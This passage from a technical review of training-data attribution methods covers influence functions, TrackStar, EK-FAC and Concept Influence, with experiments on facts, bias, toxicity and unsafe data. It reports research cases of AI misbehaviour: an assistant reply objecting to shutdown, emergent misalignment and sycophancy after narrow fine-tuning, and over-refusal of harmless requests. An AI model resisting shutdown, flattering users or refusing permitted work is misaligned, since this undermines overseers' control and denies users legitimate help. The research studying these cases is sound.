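4. Scale the list to a length of 1.
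5. Multiply the passage's list with the question's list to get the score.

The fourth step is essential because long passages tend to have large gradients and would otherwise rank highly for unrelated questions. But the scaling discards the size of the effect. If one passage would move an answer twice as far as another in the same direction, both get the same score. TrackStar therefore ranks passages without estimating what would happen if a developer deleted them. The third step has a drawback too, because a passage's score for one question depends partly on which other questions the researchers chose to include.

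### Following the course of training

Methods that examine only the finished model can miss a document that influenced it early in training. Once a model has learned a fact well, the gradient on a page that states the fact is close to zero, even if the model learned it from that page.

TracIn, from 2020, adds up the products of gradients at several checkpoints:

score = Σ η_t ∇f(θ_t) · ∇L(z, θ_t)

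where η_t is the step size at checkpoint t. This credits a document with the immediate effect of its training steps but ignores what later steps do to that effect. Applied to document A's own step in the earlier one-weight example, the sum gives 0.5, twice A's actual effect on the final weight.

SOURCE, a method that Bae, Lin and colleagues published in 2024, divides training into a few segments and assumes that the gradients and the Hessian stay roughly constant, on average, within each one. A formula can then propagate an early document's effect through the later segments, but the estimate leaves out any rapid change within a segment.

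MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, follows the effect through every training step and gives the correct 0.25 in the one-weight example. According to EleutherAI's *Bergson*, a software library that includes MAGIC, the method takes as much compute as three to five training runs. In well-behaved settings, MAGIC's scores correlate above 0.9 with the effects of retraining without groups of examples. Each calculation covers only one measured behaviour. Only the developer of a commercial model could reconstruct its original training run, and few complaints would justify the expense.

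### Sampling instead of inverting

Bayesian influence functions avoid the inverse of the Hessian altogether. Researchers let the weights wander at random near their trained values, favouring places where the loss is low. At each point they record the loss on every document of interest and the strength of the behaviour. If the behaviour tends to get stronger when the loss on a document falls, the document supports the behaviour. The estimated effect of removing it is the covariance between the two:

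change in f ≈ Cov(L(z, θ), f(θ))

Under the total loss for the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, θ should fluctuate around 4 with a variance of ¼. The covariance between θ and the loss on 10 is then −6 × ¼ = −1.5, the same value the original formula gives.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) extends the approach to individual trained networks with billions of weights. It matched the best classical approximations in accuracy. Unlike EK-FAC, it doesn't require a large calculation in advance, which makes it particularly efficient for answering a few specific questions. The formula also remains meaningful when the Hessian is singular. However, the samples add noise, and because they stay near the trained weights, the method still can't show what a model trained from scratch would have learned.

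### Gender bias in word embeddings

The most convincing success so far comes from a much simpler kind of model. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, studied GloVe, an embedding model that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. They trained it on 1.4 million *New York Times* articles and measured whether it linked science with men and the arts with women. For each science or arts word c, they calculated

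g(c) = average similarity to male words − average similarity to female words

The bias is the average of g for science words minus its average for arts words, divided by the standard deviation of g across both groups of words. It was 1.14 for the full set of articles.

GloVe makes tracing feasible because it learns from a table of counts rather than from running text. The table records how often each pair of words appears close together, and each article adds its own counts. The researchers remove an article by subtracting its counts.

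The model still had about 86 million weights, far too many for a full Hessian. Brunet and colleagues therefore treated some of them as constant when they estimated influence. The loss for each word then depends only on that word's 200 numbers, so the Hessian splits into 200 by 200 blocks that are easy to invert. They also needed to update the numbers for only the 32 words in the bias test. A language model's Hessian doesn't split this way, because each weight helps to predict many words.

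To check their estimates, Brunet and colleagues removed sets of articles, because the effect of a single article was too small to distinguish from the differences between runs, and trained five new models for each set. Across two collections of text and two kinds of association, the predicted and measured bias agreed closely, with an r² of at least 0.985 in every case, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Removing a set changed the bias significantly for 38 of the 40 sets selected by influence, compared with 2 of 36 random sets. In the newspaper corpus, removing the 1,000 articles that added most to the bias, or 0.07% of the total, reversed it.

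Most of the influential articles made intuitive sense. Obituaries of male astronomers increased the bias, and an article about the obstacles facing women in astronomy reduced it. But some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, so a search for those words would have missed them. The researchers also compared their method with one based on word counts, using a small version of Wikipedia. Removing the ten articles that the count-based method selected lowered the bias by 4%, while removing the ten that their method selected lowered it by 40%.

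The test partly explains why so few articles could reverse a bias, when the developer in the surgeon example had to remove 600 of 1,000 biographies. "Astronomy" and "hers" are the rarest words in their groups, so a few articles can move them a long way and shift the whole average. Brunet and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the measure easy to manipulate. The reversal therefore doesn't prove that the model stopped associating science with men in general. But the articles affected more than GloVe. Removing 10,000 of them, less than 1% of the corpus, reduced the bias in another embedding model, word2vec, from 1.35 to 0.11 on the same test.

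*A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (2021) uses similar scores to reweight articles instead of removing them. It lowers the weight of articles that increase the bias and raises the weight of those that counteract it.

### Facts and reasoning in large models

Grosse and colleagues found influence to be less concentrated in large language models. On their scale, a score of 1 means that adding another copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole output by about 2.7. In the eight cases they plotted for their 52-billion-weight model, no passage scored above 1 and few scored above 0.1, which corresponds to an increase in probability of about 10%. They infer that the outputs came from many passages together. Influence was still very uneven. In their 22-billion-weight model, the most influential 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive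 influence, depending on the output.

The kind of passage that was most influential also changed with model size. One test used a reply in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down and said it wanted to continue existing. For the smallest model, the most influential passages shared words such as "existing" with the reply, but one was about bishops in colonial America. For the largest, the most influential passage came from a science-fiction novel in which the crew prepares to leave the computer Hal behind. If this pattern is general, keyword searches will miss more of the influential text as models grow.

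Surprisingly, passages had a significant influence only when phrases related to the question came before phrases related to the answer. A page that says "George Washington was the first President" might therefore have little influence on how a model completes "The first President was". If a model gives a false birthday for someone, a list of birthdays arranged by date could have influenced it less than a biography that begins with the person's name, even though both contain the same error.

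These findings concern pretrained models. The reply about being shut down came from a larger, post-trained assistant, so the scores show which passages made such a reply more likely in the smaller pretrained models, not why the assistant gave it. Grosse and colleagues also set aside passages whose influence came from only a few tokens, because those passages often looked irrelevant. The researchers couldn't tell whether this influence was an error of the method or a real effect.

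In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to compare factual questions with simple mathematical problems. They studied models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights and searched 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining text. The most influential documents for a factual question often contained the answer, and different questions mostly depended on different documents. For the mathematical problems, the top documents usually didn't contain the answer. The same documents tended to influence many problems of one type, often because they demonstrated a method in formulas or code. An investigator tracing a wrong calculation may therefore have to look for faulty or missing explanations rather than the wrong number.

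### Stating a fact and influencing an answer

Chang and colleagues searched an entire pretraining corpus. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on 160 billion tokens of web text, divided into 365 million passages, and stored a shortened gradient for every passage. The index took up 87 terabytes. They then looked for the passages behind 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located.

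They scored each search method in two ways. For mean reciprocal rank, another language model judged which passages stated the fact. To measure influence, they took the finished model, trained it for one more step on a single retrieved passage, and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The table gives the average increase, in percentage points, for the top ten passages.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Increase in probability |
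|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword search) | 0.687 | 0.83 |
| Gecko (text embeddings) | 0.636 | 0.54 |
| Gradients without scaling to length 1 | 0.003 | 0.04 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 2.11 |

Keyword search scored twice as high as TrackStar on the first measure, but TrackStar scored 2.5 times as high on the second. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, even sentences known to state the fact raised the probability by only 0.52 points, while the sentences TrackStar selected raised it by 0.90.

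The influence measure somewhat favours TrackStar. For a small training step, the change in an answer is roughly the product of the two gradients, and TrackStar selects passages by a version of that product. This doesn't guarantee a good score, since unscaled gradients did very badly on the same measure. A more serious limitation is that the extra step shows how a passage affects the finished model, not what the model learned from it during training. For facts that appear many thousands of times, fewer of the top passages state the fact, possibly because the model learned it early and passages stating it no longer produce much of a gradient.

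Influential passages that don't state the fact in question can still suggest how the model reached its answer. When asked where a man named Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa. The most influential passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California, so the model may have guessed an Ethiopian city from the first name. An investigator could easily dismiss such a passage as noise. Some results are noise, such as the top passage for the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit, which advertised a podcast about comics and games.

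Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 questions that the model got wrong, this time searching for passages that supported the wrong answer. For 28.5% of them, at least one of the top ten passages stated the model's answer. Many of these answers were defensible. The model called Ricky Gervais an actor, while the answer key listed him as a comedian. It placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom, which has a park of that name, while the key placed it in Australia. More often, the passages matched only part of a name, which suggests that the model was guessing. For example, it wrongly answered that the word "Présent" is English, and one of the top passages was a notice repeating that an entry was available only in English and other languages. Correcting the corpus wouldn't help in this case because nothing in the notice is false.

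HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026) applies TrackStar to groups instead of single passages. It averages the scores within each of 576 combinations of topic and format in Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3, and tests the results by making the model unlearn selected groups. Averaging should cancel some of the noise in individual scores, but a handful of pages with a false birthday would barely change the average of such a large group.

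Deleting the highest-scoring passages and pretraining their largest models again would have taken too much computing for either Grosse and colleagues or Chang and colleagues. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports that retraining to validate its influence scores took about 5,700 GPU-hours, even though it studied only a few grammatical patterns. Sindlinger and colleagues found that high-scoring examples don't always contain the property the model learned, so a plausible list of passages is weak evidence without such a check.

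## Testing the estimates where the answer is known

When an influence method ranks a page about a different Alemayehu first, the ranking alone doesn't show whether that page shaped the model's answer or the method made a mistake. To find out how often such methods are right, researchers need cases in which they already know where a model learned something. They can create one by removing every example of a pattern from a corpus, retraining, and confirming that the model no longer knows the pattern. They can also teach a model an invented fact, so that the documents stating it are the only possible source. They then run the influence method on the full training set and count how many of the right documents it ranks near the top.

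Precision at ten is the share of a method's top ten results that belong to the right set. Recall is the share of the right set that the method finds. For example, if 50 documents teach a fact, researchers may report the fraction of them that appear in the method's top 50 results.

### Removing a pattern and looking for it

Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, with a given grammatical pattern or set of facts either included or removed. One pattern was the use of "there" with words of quantity, as in "There are few cars". A model passed a test item if it gave such a sentence a higher probability than its ungrammatical counterpart, such as "There are all cars".

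Next, they kept only the items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. They drew about five million training sentences and ranked each by its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. The table gives the results for the largest models as percentages.

| What the researchers removed | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it | Best precision at ten |
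|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with words of quantity | 98.1 | 91.3 | 86 |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | 86.0 | 54.0 | up to 51 |
| Certain question structures | 58.7 | 44.5 | up to 51 |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 75.0 | 49.9 | 30 |
| Facts, in a corpus of open-licensed text | 18.8 | 15.1 | 35 |
| Facts, in Wikipedia | 20.5 | 17.3 | 26 |

Guessing would score 50% on the grammar items and almost 0% on the facts, where a model had to pick the right answer from up to 60 options under three different wordings. The accuracy figures for facts include only facts whose two names, such as "Warsaw" and "Poland", occur together at least ten times in the corpus.

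Even 26% is far above chance, since the sentences about any one fact are a tiny share of five million. But an investigator who read the top ten results for a fact would find mostly sentences that don't state it. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top results from K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, named only one of the two entities, and 19% named both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short sentence.

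Some of the apparent misses may be real causes. To remove a fact, the researchers deleted every sentence that named both entities and, for less common names, every sentence that named either one. But they scored only sentences with both names as correct, so a sentence that mentioned only a rare name could have been deleted and still count as a miss. The grammar results also included many near misses, such as "The boy hurt his knee", which contains no reflexive but can help a model learn "The boy hurt himself".

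Of the 3,221 facts in the Wikipedia test, the full model got about 660 right, and the filtered model got 261 of those wrong. Since the filtered model's accuracy was only 3.2 points lower, it must also have got about 160 facts right that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues explain some of these gains by the loss of competing answers. Removing Warsaw from the corpus, for instance, can make Prague the model's top answer for the capital of the Czech Republic. But the two models also trained on their data in different orders, and the researchers trained each only once. Some of the 261 losses may therefore be due to chance, in which case there was no responsible text for the methods to find.

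K-FAC was the most reliable method for grammar, TrackStar was slightly better for facts, and comparing gradients without a Hessian was the weakest throughout. Ranking by difference requires a correct and an incorrect version of the same sentence. Someone complaining about a wrong birthday can supply both, because they know the true date and the false one.

### Evidence lost in the average

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used invented facts to find out why attribution methods fail. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, on documents about 50 made-up functions, each of which always returns one made-up value. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents in seven styles, including tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. The test questions used the phrase "The output of", which the researchers had banned from the documents.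 The researchers could then change one property of the training set at a time.

TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per function to below 0.1 with 50. EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and the other gradient-based methods stayed below 0.35 throughout. Random ranking would give 0.02. Adding distractors, one-line documents that copied the wording of the test questions but concerned other functions, reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero.

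Redundancy could explain part of the decline, because it shrinks each document's leave-one-out effect. The model also saw each document fewer times as the number of documents grew, because Yu and colleagues kept the number of training steps roughly constant. It went through the documents 200 times when there was one per function, but only four times when there were 50.

Their explanation is that the methods score a document by averaging over its tokens, and only a few tokens express the fact. Suppose five tokens in a 240-token document each score 1, and the rest have random scores with a standard deviation of 0.3. The five tokens raise the document's average by about 0.02, but the random scores alone make averages vary by about that much. Among thousands of documents, many irrelevant ones would rank higher by chance.

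The standard loss, −log p, which researchers call cross-entropy, makes this worse. It gives the smallest gradients to the tokens that the model predicts most confidently, and those include the facts it has learned best. Yu and colleagues compare it with the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). The gradients of the two losses are

∇(−log p) = −∇p / p

∇(−log(p/(1 − p))) = −∇p / (p(1 − p))

and therefore

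cross-entropy gradient = (1 − p) × negative log-odds gradient

The two gradients point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient is 1 − p times as long as the log-odds gradient. If the model gives a function's return value a probability of 0.99, the cross-entropy gradient for that token is only 1% as long. For a word with a probability of 0.1, it is 90% as long. Cross-entropy therefore gives more weight to tokens with low probabilities, even if they have nothing to do with the question.

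Yu and colleagues calculated gradients from the log-odds and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. The table shows how these two changes affected the recall of a simple method that multiplies gradients without a Hessian, tested with distractors and 50 documents per function.

| Tokens included in the average | Cross-entropy | Negative log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 | 0.35 |
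| Top ten | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The two changes together raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods and all the training sets. This is strong evidence that the gradients already contained the right information and that averaging had hidden it.

In a second, harder task, the model learned invented rules for sending objects to one of two queues, such as a rule that suitcases with a red strap go to "Birch". No standard gradient-based method had a recall above 0.32. In one case, cross-entropy gave the most weight to the names of the objects and ranked a correct document 1,499th out of 1,500. The log-odds version moved the weight to the names of the queues, and the document rose to 12th. Even with both changes, recall was lower than on the first task, and the best number of tokens to include was larger. Someone investigating a real complaint has no known answer to help them choose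 that number.

Yu and colleagues also tested the changes by retraining a model on an existing set of facts. Removing the documents that standard TRAK ranked highest lowered the model's accuracy by 8%, compared with 40% when they used the log-odds version. For EK-FAC, the drop grew from 30% to 46% with both changes. Limiting the average to the top ten tokens made little difference in this test, so changing the loss seems to be the more general improvement.

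All of these tests use one-token answers and at most a few thousand fine-tuning documents. A search for a false birthday in pretraining data would cover hundreds of millions of pages. The diagnosis is still relevant to such a search because the date of birth may take up only three or four tokens of a biography.

### Finding harmful training examples

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) looked for text that makes a model produce insults, threats and other toxic language. They trained Pythia-160M on a billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to score each training document by its influence on a large set of toxic sentences. They then removed the highest-scoring documents and retrained the model from scratch.

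Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose by 21%. Coalson and colleagues conclude that standard influence functions are ineffective at finding toxic training data. Many high-scoring documents contained ordinary words and punctuation that make any sentence, toxic or not, more likely.

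They therefore changed the score in two ways. They subtracted the influence on harmless sentences, and they scored each token separately:

token score = −(g_toxic − g_safe) · H⁻¹ ∇L(token)

Here g_toxic and g_safe are the average gradients of the log-probability of toxic and harmless sentences. A positive score means giving the token more weight in training would make toxic sentences more likely relative to harmless ones. The researchers selected tokens in the top 1% of scores and their immediate neighbours, starting with the documents that had the most such tokens and the highest total scores, and stopped at 2% of the corpus. During retraining, they penalised the model for giving these tokens a high probability.

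The change reduced the share of test prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts from 56.0% to 5.4%, while perplexity rose by only 4%. Perplexity rose more, by 19% and 29%, in two larger models with about a billion weights. In one of them, the method also reduced subtler forms of toxicity, such as stereotyping, by more than half.

These results don't show how much of the improvement came from better attribution. As a baseline, Coalson and colleagues removed documents that an automatic classifier had marked as toxic, and the resulting model gave toxic continuations to 30.4% of prompts. But removing a document only stops the model from learning from it, while the penalty trains the model to avoid certain words. A fairer comparison would apply the same penalty to tokens selected by the classifier. The penalty could also suppress toxic language learned from other text,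 so its success doesn't prove that the selected tokens caused the original behaviour.

Coalson and colleagues favour documents with many influential tokens, because earlier work had found that isolated influential tokens are often irrelevant. This rule conflicts with the findings of Yu and colleagues. It may suit toxic language, which tends to fill whole passages, but it could discard a page that gives a false date once, and with it the only relevant evidence.

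A large developer could at least run this method on a corpus of 6 trillion tokens. Scoring a billion tokens with a billion-weight model took 145 hours on one processor. Using Pythia-160M and some shortcuts reduced that to 7.5 hours, and the small model's scores worked about as well for training larger models. At that speed, scoring the 6 trillion tokens would take about 45,000 processor-hours.

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 ordinary ones and fine-tuned models on the mixture. In an unsafe conversation, the assistant might explain how to spread denial of a genocide. For a harder test, they added conversations in which the assistant refuses such requests. Developers often include these refusals to make models safer, so a useful method should leave them in place.

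The table gives each method's average score over three sets of unsafe conversations. A score of 1 means every unsafe conversation ranks above all the others, and a random ranking would score less than 0.01. The gradient-based scores are for Pythia-1B.

| Method | Ordinary conversations only | With refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| Wildguard (a safety classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| LESS (directions of shortened gradients) | 0.704 | 0.515 |
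| EK-FAC | 0.571 | 0.313 |

The classifier can distinguish a refusal from compliance based on the text of the reply. The gradient-based methods confused the two much more often, apparently because the conversations are so similar in style and subject.

The choice of target made an even larger difference. These scores come from comparing the training data with unsafe replies from existing collections. When the researchers instead used the fine-tuned model's own most unsafe replies, LESS's score on one set fell from 1.000 to 0.002, which is no better than chance. Coalson and colleagues also found their model's own output ineffective as a target. This is discouraging for anyone investigating a real failure, because that output is usually their only evidence.

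Jiao and colleagues then removed the 30 conversations ranked most unsafe by each method in turn and retrained the models, using the version of the test without refusals. Although Wildguard was better on average at identifying unsafe conversations, removing LESS's choices led to fewer seriously unsafe replies than removing Wildguard's in all nine combinations of model and dataset. With an 8-billion-weight Llama model and one of the datasets, 40.7% of replies were seriously unsafe when nothing was removed, 27.3% after removing Wildguard's choices and 22.7% after removing LESS's. A classifier can rate a text as harmful even when the text has little effect on the model. However, differences of a few percentage points may be noise. In one of the nine combinations, the model was slightly less safe after removing LESS's choices than with all the unsafe data left in.

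### When keyword search wins

Keyword search with BM25 doesn't involve the model, yet it easily beats every gradient-based method in some tests and does much worse in others. Jiao and colleagues obtained both results with the same models by changing the facts. Their first test used FTRACE, a collection of true facts with passages that state them. For the second, they replaced certain names in half of the relevant training examples, changing a cheese's origin from Italy to Canada, for example. A model trained on such examples may also say that an Italian businessman died in Canada, and the task is to find the altered examples behind that answer.

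The table gives results for Pythia-1B. The second and fourth rows show how often the model still gave the answer after the researchers removed each method's top-ranked examples and retrained it, so lower figures are better.

| Measure | BM25 | Best gradient-based method |
|---|---|---|
| True facts: recall in the top 50 | 0.780 | 0.226 |
| True facts: answers left after removal | 0.493 | 0.367 |
| Altered names: recall in the top 50 | 0.305 | 0.500 |
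| Altered names: answers left after removal | 0.179 | 0.124 |

In the test with true facts, the question shares distinctive words with the supporting passages, so BM25 finds those passages easily. A question about the businessman and a sentence about the cheese share almost no words except "Canada", which also appears in true statements about that country.

The same explanation fits the other tests. Yu and colleagues gave every function a unique name, and BM25 did well throughout because a question and its documents share that name. BM25 had perfect precision on reflexives in the grammar tests of Sindlinger and colleagues. The two sentences in each test differ only in a word such as "himself", so ranking by the difference between them selects sentences that contain that word. This procedure works badly for facts. If the two sentences are "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", they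 differ only in the country, so any sentence about France scores well.

The better method differs between the first two rows of the table, as it did between the two measures in the experiment by Chang and colleagues. BM25 found far more of the passages that state a fact, but removing the passages LESS had chosen did more to stop the model from stating that fact. The labels in FTRACE record which passages contain a fact, not which ones the model learned it from, and these models may already have learned many of the facts in pretraining. Tests with invented functions don't have this problem because the model couldn't have learned the answers anywhere else.

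### Rewriting influential examples instead of deleting them

Coalson and colleagues found that retraining without the highest-scoring examples often changes a model less than expected. This could mean that the scoring method chose the wrong examples or that deleting examples is a weak way to change a model. Luo, Wang and colleagues separated these explanations in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) by making different changes to the same examples.

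One study tested whether models decline questions that nobody can answer, such as when artificial intelligence will take over the world. The study used EK-FAC to rank the supervised fine-tuning data by influence on this behaviour, and selected the 2.5% predicted to strengthen the behaviour most and the 2.5% predicted to weaken it most. It then deleted these examples, doubled their weight in training, or kept the questions and rewrote the replies, retraining the model each time with the data in the same order. The four models had between 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

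Deleting or doubling the examples had small and unstable effects, sometimes in the opposite direction from the prediction, and giving them other weights didn't help. Rewriting the replies did work. Models declined more unanswerable questions when the new replies declined to answer, and fewer when the new replies attempted an answer. Rewriting these examples also had a larger effect than rewriting randomly chosen ones in the same way.

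They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2. The table compares the effects of changing the examples predicted to strengthen refusal with those of changing random examples. WJB-Harmful and HarmBench test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and XSTest includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Change | WJB-Harmful | HarmBench | XSTest |
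|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.472 |
| Double the weight | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.536 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
| Rewrite random examples to encourage refusal | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.334 | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| Rewrite random examples to discourage refusal | 0.346 | 0.631 | 0.444 |

Luo and colleagues attribute the fall in the XSTest score to the safer model refusing too many harmless requests. That can't be the whole explanation, because the score fell just as far when they rewrote the examples to discourage refusal. The advantage of influential examples over random ones also varies. On WJB-Harmful, discouraging refusal worked almost as well with random examples.

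The influence formula predicts what happens when an example gets slightly more or less weight. It doesn't predict the effect of a new reply, which has a different gradient. The experiment therefore shows that the method can find good places to teach the model something new, but not that the original examples caused the behaviour. Deleting or doubling those examples had little effect, which suggests they didn't cause it, although another possible explanation is that the remaining 97.5% of the data taught the same behaviour.

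The result suggests that correcting faulty pages is a better way to repair a model than deleting them. The model can learn the right date from a corrected page, but if the page is deleted, it has to learn from whatever remains. Luo and colleagues tested this kind of change only in fine-tuning, where a few thousand examples can change a model's behaviour. They also chose behaviours for which an opposite reply is easy to write.

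### Judging attribution by its use in pretraining

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging attribution by a different test: whether it helps developers choose better pretraining data. A ranking of documents is useful mainly for the training run that produced it. But if researchers can work out what the influential documents have in common, such as a structure or type of explanation, they can turn that property into a rule for selecting data and test the rule on other corpora and models.

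The argument depends on distinguishing how much a document has already contributed to a model's training from how much it would contribute if shown next. A document that taught the model something early on may be useless later because the model has already learned it. Another may have no effect until the model has learned the prerequisites.

They also separate several claims that researchers tend to conflate. A high influence score is not evidence that a document will be useful in future training. A pattern that makes sense to a reader may not be the one the model depends on. And if changing the data improves a model, the reason for making the change may still be wrong. They apply these distinctions to Coalson and colleagues' token penalty, which clearly reduced toxicity. They consider it unresolved whether the selected property would carry over to a different corpus, or whether the method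 would beat a classifier that needs little compute once the compute for calculating influence is included.

Matlin and colleagues report no experiments of their own, but they say their position would be wrong if selection rules derived from attribution didn't outperform simpler ones on new corpora for the same total computation. That total includes the computation needed to discover the rules.

In one experiment, Jiao and colleagues took a partly trained model with a billion weights, used different methods to choose 100,000 passages out of a million, and trained it a little further on each selection. Passages chosen at random led to an average score of 49.83 on seven standard tests. Those chosen by comparing gradients led to 50.26 but required 11 times as much computation. A classifier that rates how educational a passage is led to 50.63 with 7% more computation than random selection. Repeated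 runs differed by no more than about 0.1, so the classifier's lead is probably real. This is a poor early result for attribution, but it isn't conclusive, because the gradient method ranked individual passages and nobody tried to extract a general rule from them.

The proposed standard also doesn't account for the needs of people who complain about a model. Max Schrems would want to know which pages led ChatGPT to get his birthday wrong, even if the answer didn't help train its successor. A method could identify those pages correctly and still choose training data less well than a classifier for educational value, which can't detect a wrong birthday.

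## Tracing through a model's internal representations

A gradient-based method needs a target, and using the faulty reply itself often works badly. In one of their tests, Jiao and colleagues found that LESS did no better than chance when the target was the model's own unsafe replies. A training example can resemble a reply in topic, length or tone without sharing its fault. Several recent methods therefore use a measurement taken inside the model as the target instead.

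### Describing a behaviour as a direction

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Unlike the model's weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next, activations depend on the text. A model with 7 billion weights typically has about 4,000 activations per token in each layer.

Suppose a layer had only two activations. If they average (3, 1) over harmful replies and (1, 1) over harmless ones, the difference is (2, 0). Scaling this to length 1 gives the direction v = (1, 0). To score a new text, a researcher multiplies its activations by v, entry by entry, and adds up the results. Activations of (4, 2) score 4, while activations of (0, 5) score 0. Researchers call such a direction, or a simple classifier that serves the same purpose, a probe.

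Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Researchers label each feature by reading the texts that activate it.

A direction may accompany a behaviour without affecting it. Researchers test this by steering, which means adding the direction v to the model's activations while it writes. If the replies become more harmful, the direction affects the behaviour.

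The simplest way to look for the responsible data is to run the model over every training text and keep the texts that score highest on v. But a text can score highly just because it is about the concept, even if the model learned nothing from it. Researchers can instead use gradients to estimate whether training on the text would raise the score.

### Where knowledge sits and which data put it there

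Most research on a model's internal activity tries to locate the parts of the model responsible for an output. Researchers copy activations from one prompt into another to see which layer changes the answer, or they edit a small set of weights until the model states a different fact. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) points out that such work describes what a part of the network computes but not which training data produced it.

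Even a perfect description of the weights would not identify the data that produced them, because different data can produce the same weights. In the earlier one-weight example, training on document A and then on document B moved the weight from 0 to 1.75. A single step on a document whose loss is lowest at 3.5 would have done the same, and nobody could tell from the finished model which had happened. Similarly, an engineer who found the weights behind a false birthday might be able to overwrite the date without learning which pages it came from.

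Two large research teams have also moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued that aim by breaking networks into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has turned towards work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including investigating the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is a concern that more capable models do more of their reasoning internally, where people can't follow it by reading the output. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is optimistic about explaining networks in detail, and has the working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to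 trillions of weights. Even if that is right, they would still need a separate method to find the documents that shaped each neuron.

### Concept Influence

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, keep the influence function but change the behaviour it measures. Instead of the probability of a particular reply, they use the model's score on a direction v at one layer, for a test input x:

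f(θ) = v · a(x; θ)

influence of example z on the concept = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here a(x; θ) stands for the activations. A positive result means that giving z more weight in training would strengthen the concept.

Using a concept as the target instead of a reply should favour meaning over shared wording. The log-probability of a reply is a sum over its tokens, so every token contributes to the gradient, relevant or not. When the target is a concept, the gradient with respect to the activations is the concept vector v, whatever the test input. This reduces the dependence on wording but does not remove it, because the input's wording still determines how each weight affects the activations.

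In one example, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending violence, and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and the law. Kowal and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to group the training examples by feature. The groups that ranked highest by ordinary influence concerned legal terms, tax relief and food. Those that ranked highest by Concept Influence concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, and almost all of their influence came from the harmful part of the training data.

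In a larger test, the researchers used four fine-tuning sets in which half of the examples contained offensive opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in mathematics. Training on such narrow faults can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers ranked the examples by each method, removed the highest-ranked ones, retrained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and had another language model rate how "evil" its answers were.

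Concept Influence worked best on all four sets. Results were broadly similar for a Llama model and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Training only on the most influential 10–20% of examples could produce a more harmful model than training on the full set. With insecure code, the harmfulness rating rose from about 1 to about 10 out of 100.

### What the twentyfold speed-up leaves out

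Kowal and colleagues also derive faster methods by simplifying the formula.

1. Replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves −∇f · ∇L(z).
2. Ignore the way that the weights connect the activations of different texts. This leaves −v · ∇ₐL(z), where ∇ₐ is the gradient with respect to the activations on the training example.
3. Replace this gradient with a difference between two replies to the same prompt p, the training reply r and the model's own reply r′. The result, v · [a(p, r) − a(p, r′)], is called the projection difference.
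4. Leave out the model's own reply. The remaining score, v · a(p, r), is called the Vector Filter.

The table gives the time each method took to score 1,000 examples.

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Vector Filter | 57 |

The reported twentyfold speed-up therefore applies only to the Vector Filter. Concept Influence is no faster than an ordinary influence function, and the times for both exclude approximating the Hessian. At these speeds, scoring the 365 million passages that Chang and colleagues searched would take about 240 days with the Vector Filter and about 13.5 years with Concept Influence on the same hardware, although a developer could divide the work among many processors.

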